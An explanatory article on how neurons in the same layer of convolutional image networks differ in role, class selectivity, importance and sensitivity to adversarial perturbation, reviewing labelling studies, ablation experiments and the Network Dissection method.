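# How neurons in the same layer of an image network differ in role and importance

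## What a neuron is in an image network, and what it means for neurons to differ

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for every label on a fixed list, such as "bedroom" or "school bus". The label with the highest score is the network's prediction. The network computes these scores through a series of layers, each containing tens to thousands of small computing elements called neurons. Engineers choose how many neurons a layer has, but training determines what each neuron does. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights over many labelled pictures to improve the network's predictions.

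Researchers who examined trained networks reported that neurons in the same layer respond to different things, and that the predictions depend on some neurons more than on others. Papers often state these findings together, but they are separate. For example, knowing that a neuron responds only to beds is not enough to determine whether the network would do worse without it.

### From pixels to class scores

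The studies concern convolutional networks. A good specimen is VGG-16, one of the designs that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested. Its input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of weights covering a window of 3 by 3 pixels. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values in the window, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting grid of numbers is the filter's activation map. It is high wherever the image matches the pattern in the weights. In symbols, filter $m$ has at position $p$ the activation

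$$a_m(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_m + \sum_{c}\sum_{q} w_{m,c,q}\, x_c(p+q)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input map (in the first layer, one of the three colours), $q$ runs over the nine cells of the window, and $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and constant.

VGG-16 has 64 filters in its first layer, and each produces one map. Each filter in the second layer spans all 64 maps, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Five pooling steps through the network each halve the height and width of the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. The number of filters per layer grows to 512, and in the last convolutional layer each filter produces a map of 14 by 14 values.

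The receptive field of a value in a map is the part of the image that can affect it. It grows with depth, from 3 by 3 pixels after one layer of small filters to 5 by 5 after two and 7 by 7 after three, and it grows faster once pooling begins. These sizes are upper limits. In a network with an older layout, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found that neurons at the end of the convolutional layers drew on a square about 72 pixels wide, although the geometry allowed 195. Neurons at different depths also respond to different things. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe a progression from edges in the early layers through textures to object-like patterns at the end, but warn that some neurons in the middle fit no meaningful description.

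The last stage turns maps into scores. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers for this, in which every neuron has a weight for every output of the layer before and produces a single number. The final layer has one neuron per class, and a function known as softmax converts its scores into probabilities that sum to one. The ResNet design of He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, is simpler at this end. It averages each map over the whole image and applies one linear layer, so the score of class $y$ is

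$$s_y = b_y + \sum_m \bar{a}_m W_{m,y}$$

where $\bar{a}_m$ is the average activation of neuron $m$ and $W_{m,y}$ is the weight from that neuron to the class. Each neuron adds one term to the sum, and the term can count for the class or against it.

### Why one channel counts as one neuron

The activation map of one filter is also called a channel. A 14 by 14 channel holds 196 values, and each could be called a neuron. The familiar figure of 650,000 neurons for AlexNet, an early image network, comes from counting that way. If each channel is counted as one neuron instead, AlexNet's five convolutional layers have 1,376.

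Research on individual neurons nearly always counts each channel as one neuron, because all 196 values in a channel's map come from the same weights, applied at 196 places. The values differ only in where in the image the pattern occurs, so there is no point in asking whether they differ in role. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore treat the learned filter as the basic unit of computation. When Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, remove a neuron from a convolutional network, they silence its entire map. "Unit", "channel" and "feature map" are other names for the same thing. A neuron's activation is the strength of its response, either at one position or averaged over the map.

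Treating each channel as a neuron is still a convention, however. The distinctions a network relies on might correspond to weighted combinations of many channels rather than to single ones, in which case researchers would miss them by studying one channel at a time.

### The networks and image collections

Three network designs and three collections of pictures recur in the experiments.

- AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers (of 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 neurons) and three fully connected ones, with some 60 million weights in all.
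- VGG-16, from 2014, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Versions for small images often keep only one of the three.
- ResNet, from 2015, is a family of networks of 18 to 152 layers. Shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.
- ImageNet consists of photographs with labels for objects. The usual version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, many of them animals.
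- Places consists of photographs with labels for scenes, such as kitchen or coast. Places205 has 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365 has 1.6 million in 365.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels.

The difference between ImageNet and Places matters because a network trained on Places gets no labels for objects such as beds. If one of its neurons responds to beds, the network has learned that category while learning to tell bedrooms from kitchens.

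### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Given a network $F$ and a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker wants an image $x'$ with $F(x') \neq y$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation size. The most common distance, the $L_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any single colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a perturbation size of 8 lets the attacker shift each value by up to about 3% of its range. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

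Attackers find the right changes with the tool that training also uses, the gradient. Training starts from the loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the correct label, and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone, makes the same calculation for each pixel value, and moves the pixels to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in many small steps:

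$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $\alpha$ the step size. Each step moves every colour value up or down by $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, used ten steps of about 2.5 for a perturbation size of 8. Ten such steps in one direction would shift a value by 25, but the projection limits the shift to 8.

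That is the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class instead. Both forms of PGD are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD has become the standard attack for testing defences.

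Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 that classified 91.1% of clean images correctly. Under PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 20.6% at a perturbation size of 2 and to 0.1% at a size of 8, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Adversarial training is the usual defence. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) sets it out as two nested steps. The inner step searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, usually with PGD, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

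$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

In practice, the training often mixes clean and altered images. Trained on equal shares of the two, the VGG-16 of Zhang and colleagues kept 37.2% accuracy against PGD at a perturbation size of 8, but its accuracy on clean images dropped six points to 85.1%.

### Four ways in which neurons can differ

To say that two neurons in a layer differ can mean at least four things.

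Neurons in the same layer may differ in role, which is what a neuron responds to, such as beds, wheels or a striped texture. Researchers identify a neuron's role by checking which images, and which regions of those images, activate it most.

Their class selectivity may differ. This is an index of how far a neuron favours one class over the rest. Morcos and colleagues borrowed it from neuroscience:

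$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a neuron equally active on every class, to 1, for a neuron active on only one. Suppose a neuron in a CIFAR-10 network responds to wheels, with an average activation of 4 on cars, 4 on trucks and 0 on the other eight classes. Its selectivity is (4 − 4/9) / (4 + 4/9), or 0.8. A neuron that responds to blue patches would score 0 if the patches appeared equally in all ten classes, even though its role would be clear. Morcos and colleagues note that the index also gives a low score to a neuron that carries a little information about every class.

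Neurons may differ in importance, meaning how much the network's predictions depend on them. How important a neuron is depends on the measure used. The most direct measure is ablation, in which researchers set the neuron's output to zero, change nothing else, and see how much accuracy the network loses without retraining. They can measure the loss across all classes together (the overall accuracy drop) or for one class at a time (the class accuracy drop).

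Finally, neurons may differ in their sensitivity to attack, which is how much their output changes on average between a clean image and its adversarial version. A large change is not always harmful. If the weights leading out of a neuron are close to zero, even a large change in its output will barely affect the class scores.

A single neuron can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed one neuron from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places365. The neuron's role was clear because it responded most strongly to beds. The overall accuracy drop was small, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the class accuracy drop was 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The 365 classes are equally large, so losing 23 points on one of them lowers overall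 accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

We cannot infer a neuron's importance from its role. If two neurons both respond to lamps, removing either one may have little effect on the network, because the other still responds to them. The network may also depend heavily on a neuron whose responses no word describes.

### The claim and its citations

To justify studying adversarial robustness neuron by neuron, Zhang and colleagues cited prior studies as showing that different neurons, even within the same layer, "play different roles and possess different importance" for a model's prediction. The studies were *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017), *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), and the 2015 paper by Zhou and colleagues.

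These citations support the first half of the sentence, because both papers study role. In the 2015 study, people labelled what each neuron responded to, and in *Network Dissection* an automatic procedure matched neurons to labelled concepts. Neither team removed any neurons. Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of the pictures or deleted whole segments, and watched how the network's responses changed. Later in their paper, Zhang and colleagues also wrongly cite the 2015 study as a precedent for suppressing and ablating neurons. Bau and colleagues say that their measure "does not gauge the discriminative power of the representation".

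The third citation comes a little closer. Dong and colleagues mainly compared what neurons respond to in clean and in attacked images, but near the end of the paper they dropped neurons one at a time from adversarially trained networks to find those with the most influence on a given prediction. They illustrated this with the top two neurons for each of a handful of pictures, but did not measure how importance varies across a layer.

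So the part of the claim about importance needs other evidence. Morcos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues had already published some in 2018, from experiments in which they removed neurons one by one and measured the loss in performance, but Zhang and colleagues cite neither study.

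## Studies in which people labelled what each neuron responds to

The simplest way to find a neuron's role is to collect the pictures that activate it most and ask people what those pictures have in common. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2015 for the convolutional layers of two networks, to find out whether a network that learns to recognise scenes also learns to recognise the objects in them.

Both networks had the same AlexNet-type design, so differences between their neurons must come from training. One was trained on objects from ImageNet and classified 57.4% of test images correctly, while the other was trained on scenes from Places205 and reached 50.0%.

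Before examining single neurons, the team compared whole layers and found that the two networks responded similarly in early layers but diverged with depth. They ran about 200,000 pictures, roughly half centred on an object and half showing a scene, through the object-trained and scene-trained networks, and picked the 100 that produced the highest average activation in each layer. In the second layer, object pictures made up 55% of the top 100 for the object-trained network and 47% for the scene-trained one. In the last layer before the class scores, the figures were 78% and 24%.

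### From the strongest pictures to a label

For each neuron, Zhou and colleagues kept the pictures with the highest activation and tested which part of each picture caused the response, since the network's geometry gives only an upper limit on the size of that part. They covered a square of 11 by 11 pixels with a random patch, ran the altered picture through the network, and recorded how much the neuron's activation changed. They repeated this across the picture, moving the square three pixels at a time, which produced about 5,000 altered copies of each picture. A large change meant that the neuron's response depended on the covered spot. To estimate the neuron's actual receptive field, they centred the resulting maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them over its top pictures. The receptive field was 18 pixels wide in the first layer, close to the limit of 19, and 60 pixels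 wide in the fourth, less than half the limit of 131.

The team used these receptive fields to crop each picture to the regions that produced the response. They showed 60 cut-outs per neuron to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker described the common theme in their own words and marked the pictures that did not fit it. The worker also assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the team included three pictures to which the neuron responded very negatively, and workers could not submit the task until they had rejected all three.

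A neuron's precision is the share of the 60 pictures that fitted its theme. Zhou and colleagues required a precision of 75% before counting a neuron as having a clear theme. Neurons labelled "legs" (96%) and "lamps" (84%) met this threshold, but those labelled "pool table" (70%) and "shrubs" (54%) did not.

One weakness of this procedure is that the same worker chose the theme and counted the exceptions to it. A broad theme has fewer exceptions than a narrow one, so "furniture" will nearly always score at least as well as "wardrobe".

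### What the workers reported

In every layer, about 60% of the neurons passed the 75% mark. Those in the early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while responses to objects and scenes became common in the later layers. Among the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer in the scene-trained network, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Neurons for the same kind of object still differed from each other. Each lamp neuron responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people neurons responded to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things.

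Another 115 neurons in that layer detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these neurons were not fully trained, or that they respond to textures or parts. Zhou and colleagues use "object" broadly, since their list of detected objects includes grass, sky and road.

In the object-trained network, fifteen neurons in the last convolutional layer responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, which fits the many animal classes in ImageNet. Overall, this network had more neurons for object parts and fewer for whole objects than the scene-trained network, even though it was the only one trained with object labels.

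The paper doesn't report how well two workers agreed about the same neuron, but *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), a much larger labelling effort, does. Three people described each of some 20,000 neurons in seven networks, based on the 15 pictures that activated it most strongly. Agreement was low, averaging between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network, on a measure of text similarity where identical sentences score 1. Part of the disagreement is in wording. For example, three people described one AlexNet neuron as responding to "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", though they had evidently seen the same pattern. But the labels are still too noisy to serve as a standard of truth. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) tested several automatic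 methods against them and found that describing every neuron as "depictions" matched the human labels better than any method's real descriptions did.

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues reused Zhou and colleagues' labels to check an automatic labelling method.

### Why the correlation of 0.84 is only indirect evidence of importance

Zhou and colleagues also asked why the network had learned these objects and not others. They used 8,220 pictures from the same 205 scene categories, taken from SUN, a collection in which people had outlined and named every object. They identified the most useful kind of object for recognising each category, then counted how many categories each kind of object was most useful for. This count had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of neurons that detected the object. The correlation between the number of neurons and how often the object appears in the pictures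 was only 0.54. The network had apparently learned the objects that help to tell scenes apart, and not just the common ones.

The correlation shows that training tends to produce more neurons for objects that are useful for the task, but it doesn't show how much the network relies on any one of those neurons. The calculation compares kinds of object, not individual neurons, so all nine neurons for people share one score, and the 115 neurons that detect no object are left out. Each object's usefulness is also calculated from the human annotations alone, without running the network. Having 15 neurons for buildings could even make each one less important to the network's predictions.

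A second experiment in the same paper tests the network's predictions by altering pictures. Starting from a scene that the network classified correctly, the team deleted one segment at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed remained at the end in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%. Size alone can hardly explain this, since walls fill much of most bedroom pictures. The network's classification of a scene as a bedroom clearly depends on the bed, but the experiment doesn't show whether it depends on one bed neuron or on dozens that each respond a little to beds.

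One labelling study, *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), connected labels to importance for individual neurons. It examined the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet retrained to locate objects. For each neuron and each of 16 object classes, an expert looked at the ten pictures of that class that activated the neuron most strongly and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing in the highlighted area. On average, 7% of the neurons responded to a nameable part of the object, such as a wheel, 3% to something in the background and 10% to something else, often a colour or texture. The rest showed no consistent theme. These shares are far below Zhou and colleagues' 60%, but the test was harder, because a neuron that responds to dog faces counts as a failure when the pictures show cars.

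The team then silenced each neuron and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell. About nine neurons per class accounted for most of the drop, and 40% of those responded to a nameable part, compared with 7% of all neurons. So neurons that responded to nameable parts were much more common among the important neurons in this network, although most of the important ones did not respond to such a part.

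### The bias of judging by top pictures

All these labels are based on the few pictures that a neuron responds to most strongly. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) had already pointed out in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that if a neuron's ten strongest pictures all show cats, we still do not know how it responds to other cats. A true cat neuron would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet-type network, they found few neurons that came close to this for any class. Most of the information about classes was spread over several neurons.

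A neuron can fail the standard for a cat detector by not responding to a cat (a miss) or by responding to something else (a false alarm). A list of the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly shows no misses, and only the false alarms strong enough to make the list.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, counted both kinds of error. They ran 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet pictures through an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded the responses of about 5,200 neurons in its last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers after it. To imitate the 2015 test without hiring workers, they took the 60 pictures that activated each neuron most strongly and calculated the share that belonged to the most common ImageNet class among them.

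The main example is a neuron in the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies. It counts as a Monarch detector under the 75% rule, and its class selectivity of 0.92 also suggests that it is one. Yet Monarch pictures produce activations across the neuron's whole range, and 72 of the 1,241 produce no response.

Gale and colleagues also report that only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures, or 5%, lie above the threshold set by the top 60. This percentage is not very informative, because only 60 pictures can be in a neuron's top 60, so even a perfect Monarch detector would score under 5%. A fairer measure is the share of a class's pictures that activate the neuron more than any picture outside the class. A perfect detector would score 100%, and the best neuron in the network scored 8%, again for Monarchs.

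Their count of false alarms needs similar care. For each neuron they looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is

$$\text{informedness} = H - F$$

where $H$ is the share of the class above the threshold (the hit rate) and $F$ is the share of all other pictures above it. The Monarch neuron reached 0.82, which is high. But about 99% of the pictures above its threshold were not Monarchs, and no neuron in the sample did better than 96%. The reason is largely that Monarchs are rare, at about one picture in 580. Suppose a neuron responded to every Monarch and to just 10% of the other pictures. It would produce some 72,000 false alarms against 1,241 hits, so 98% of its responses would be wrong. A neuron like that is useless as a Monarch detector on its own, but it still carries a good deal of information that later layers can combine with other evidence.

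These corrections don't change the finding that a neuron's top 60 pictures make it look more selective than it is. The class selectivity index overstates selectivity even more. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons sampled scored above 0.9 on the index, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 pictures from one class.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied both ways of judging neurons to the same layer, so the results can be compared directly. Out of 105 object parts with known positions in the pictures, experts who looked at top-ten pictures found neurons for 59. When the team scored the neurons as detectors over the whole collection, counting misses and false alarms, only 34 parts passed, even with the best combination of neurons for each part. False alarms were the main reason parts failed. When a combination only had to find more than half of the examples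 of a part, however often it misfired, 71 parts passed. The stricter test also required accurate positions, so the drop from 59 to 34 does not measure the bias of top pictures alone.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

Another way to check a label is to test whether the person who formed it can use it to predict the neuron's response. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people some pictures that activated a neuron very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but people chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to activate the neuron as much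 as possible.

The new pictures also came from the two extremes, which makes the task as easy as possible. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on 767 neurons in nine networks, with about 30 people per neuron. On the easy version, people scored around 80% with photographs for every network, and none of the modern designs beat GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. For two networks, the study also used a harder version, which took the strongly activating picture from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell nearly to chance. The neurons people understood best on the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best on the harder one.

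The study also found that people could predict the responses of some neurons much better than those of others in the same network. These differences were much larger than the differences between networks. For most network designs, a neuron's depth explained little of the differences within a network.

Even the 80% figure overstates how well people understood the neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the neuron's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about its role. This should have left people guessing, but they still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that does not rely on convolution, because the weakly activating examples let them rule out the wrong answer. Measured against these baselines, the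 ResNet-50's 83% is a gain of 23 points and the transformer's 80% is a gain of 27, which puts the transformer ahead.

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the spot in a new picture where the response would be strongest, instead of choosing between two pictures. Typical scores for six vision transformers were between 71 and 86, where 50 is chance. These scores are for combinations of neurons, which the team extracted from each network's activations with a sparse autoencoder because they considered single neurons too prone to respond to several unrelated things. When people described these combinations in words, their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as the network whose combinations they described most confidently scored lowest on the clicking test.

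*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of a neuron's behaviour a short description can cover. The team took descriptions that five automatic methods had written for 200 neurons in two networks. Workers marked which pictures contained the thing described, in a sample that was not limited to the pictures that activated the neuron most. The team then estimated the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activation over the entire collection. The average correlation for each method was between 0.12 and 0.19. Workers' mistakes lower these figures (they were wrong on about 13% of pictures in a trial), and a yes-or-no mark cannot closely match a graded response. Still, the best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activation rather than just the top end, as one would expect if the top pictures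 are misleading.

### Replies open to Zhou and colleagues

The 2015 paper is less exposed to this criticism than its 75% rule suggests, because its authors did test some neurons on more than their top pictures. They ran the SUN pictures through the scene-trained network and compared the neurons' responses with the outlined objects. They reported average precision, which one computes by lowering the threshold from the strongest response downwards and averaging the precision along the way, so that both misses and false alarms count against the neuron. They also reported the IoU, the overlap between the responding region and the object divided by the area the two cover together. These are their eight illustrated examples:

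| Object | Average precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

Zhou and colleagues called the performance of many neurons "very high". That is fair for beds, but the other seven stay below 50%. The wardrobe neuron is a weak detector, even though workers had labelled it from its top pictures.

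Specialisation is a better defence of the idea that neurons with poor scores can still have definite roles. If six neurons each detect a different type of lamp, each will miss most lamps because the label "lamp" is too broad for it. The experiment on object parts gives this some support, where the best combinations of neurons reached a mean average precision of 24.2%, against 19.0% for the best single neurons. The gain is modest, so misses by specialists explain only part of the poor scores.

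Zhou and colleagues could also object that Gale and colleagues mostly tested the wrong kind of network. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues claimed that object detectors emerge especially in networks trained on scenes, but the Monarch neuron is in a network trained on objects. Gale and colleagues did test two scene-trained networks, choosing from each the neuron that an automatic method had rated the best bus detector. Neither neuron reached 75% precision for buses, though two neurons are a small sample.

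In a later test, people judged synthetic images made for AlexNet's neurons. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer gave images that people consistently recognised as an object. This is compatible with the 60% from 2015, because the earlier test counted colours, shapes and textures as successes, while the later one counted them as failures.

Part of the dispute is over how selective a neuron must be to be called an "object detector", which Gale and colleagues concede is a "terminological point". They would accept a neuron that responds to most examples of a class and has more hits than false alarms, but they found none. The claim that neurons in a layer differ in role requires only that different neurons respond more to different things. Gale and colleagues themselves say the Monarch neuron responds to a feature that they could not identify but that is more common in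 Monarchs than in other classes.

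## Automatic matching of neurons to labelled concepts

Labelling thousands of neurons by hand is slow, and a label based on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't show how often the neuron fails to respond to the labelled concept. Bau and colleagues' 2017 method, Network Dissection, addresses both problems. After people outline the concepts in a collection of pictures, a program can compare any number of neurons with those outlines and score each one on the whole collection.

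### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

The team merged five existing image sets into Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". It has more than 60,000 pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels apply to outlined regions, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture. The number of pictures per concept varies widely, averaging 59,250 for colours, 491 for objects and 38 for scenes.

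The procedure has five steps for each neuron $k$:

1. Run every picture $x$ through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture, filling in values between neighbouring positions, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. The marked region is the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$.
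4. Compare the masks with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$ by computing the IoU over the whole collection.
5. Call the neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the one with the highest score.

The IoU adds up the overlaps across pictures before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

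The sums cover only pictures with at least one label from the same group as $c$, such as textures. To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector, which they call the number of unique detectors.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a neuron's masks cover 10,000 pixels, beds cover 60,000, and the two overlap on 5,000. Together they cover 65,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000/65,000, or 0.077. The neuron easily counts as a bed detector, even though its masks miss 92% of the bed pixels and half the pixels they mark are not bed. The score is still well above chance, because masks covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 for any concept. The highest score among the detectors that Bau and colleagues illustrate is 0.293, for a train detector in a 152-layer ResNet.

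The fixed threshold in step 2 also limits how high the score can go. Every neuron's masks cover about 0.5% of all pixels, whatever the neuron responds to. For a concept that covers a share $p$ of the pixels, the IoU can therefore be no higher than roughly

$$\frac{\min(p,\; 0.005)}{\max(p,\; 0.005)}$$

If the concept covers 12.5% of the pixels, the limit is 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, so no neuron can count as a detector for a more common concept, however faithfully it responds. Nor can a neuron count as a detector for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, because the concept is too small compared with the masks. These limits are approximate because the threshold is based on all pictures and the IoU on only some of them. In the bed example, the limit is 10,000/60,000, or 0.167, so the neuron scored almost half the maximum.

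An IoU of 0.04 can be the best possible result for one concept and a poor match for another. Comparing scores for the same concept across networks is safer, which is mostly how Bau and colleagues use them. They report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

### How well the labels describe the neurons

Bau and colleagues had workers check neuron labels in an AlexNet trained on Places205. For each neuron, a worker saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people, and the workers were not told which were which. The comparison covered only neurons for which people had written descriptions that other people accepted.

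| Convolutional layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

The automatic labels are best in the last layer, but even there workers rejected 29% of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, breaks the results down by type of concept. In the last layer, workers accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 90% of the human labels for neurons that respond to objects, but 39% and 96% for neurons that respond to textures. Some automatic labels are wrong because Broden has no word for the pattern a neuron responds to, so the program can only offer the nearest word. For example, people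 described one neuron in the fourth layer as responding to horizontal lines, but the program labelled it "crosswalk".

Like the 2015 labelling, this check relies on top pictures and so favours broad labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures of animals, three of which show a dog or a cat. Both "animal" and the correct label, "pet", get a perfect score when judged only by the pictures that activate the neuron. The IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal".

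Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. In the missing-labels test, they randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, as if the description were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of neurons, both in real image and language networks and in idealised simulations.

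Only five measures, including IoU, passed. In the real networks, IoU dropped for 93.6% of neurons when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra labels. The share of top pictures that fit the description, which is what the workers had judged, dropped for 98.7% of neurons when labels were missing but for none when there were extra labels.

The checks are a minimum requirement, and IoU did less well in a harder comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions of neurons above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They used neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in the final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Plain correlation between activation and concept scored 0.88, and IoU scored 0.81. The researchers think IoU probably scored lower because of its threshold, which discards how strongly a neuron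 responds, and because no single threshold suits every neuron. They tuned the threshold to each network, whereas Network Dissection always uses 0.5%.

### What affects the number and type of detectors

In both an object-trained and a scene-trained AlexNet, the automatic labels confirm the progression across layers from colours and textures to parts and objects that people had found by eye. Neurons in the fifth layer match different concepts, which is direct evidence that neurons in the same layer differ in role.

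The training task affects which roles appear. Networks trained on Places have more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, probably because recognising a scene involves recognising many kinds of object. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures or colouring grey ones. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network trained to add colour had almost no colour detectors because its input pictures had no colour.

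A neuron's role can also change with further training. When an ImageNet network was retrained on Places365, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. Many of the others switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, one that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls.

Deeper designs tend to have more unique detectors, with ResNet first and AlexNet last. However, ResNet also has many more neurons in the layer examined, and VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per neuron. Width also affects the count. Tripling the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet to 768 neurons and removing the fully connected layers produced many more unique detectors at almost the same accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few more.

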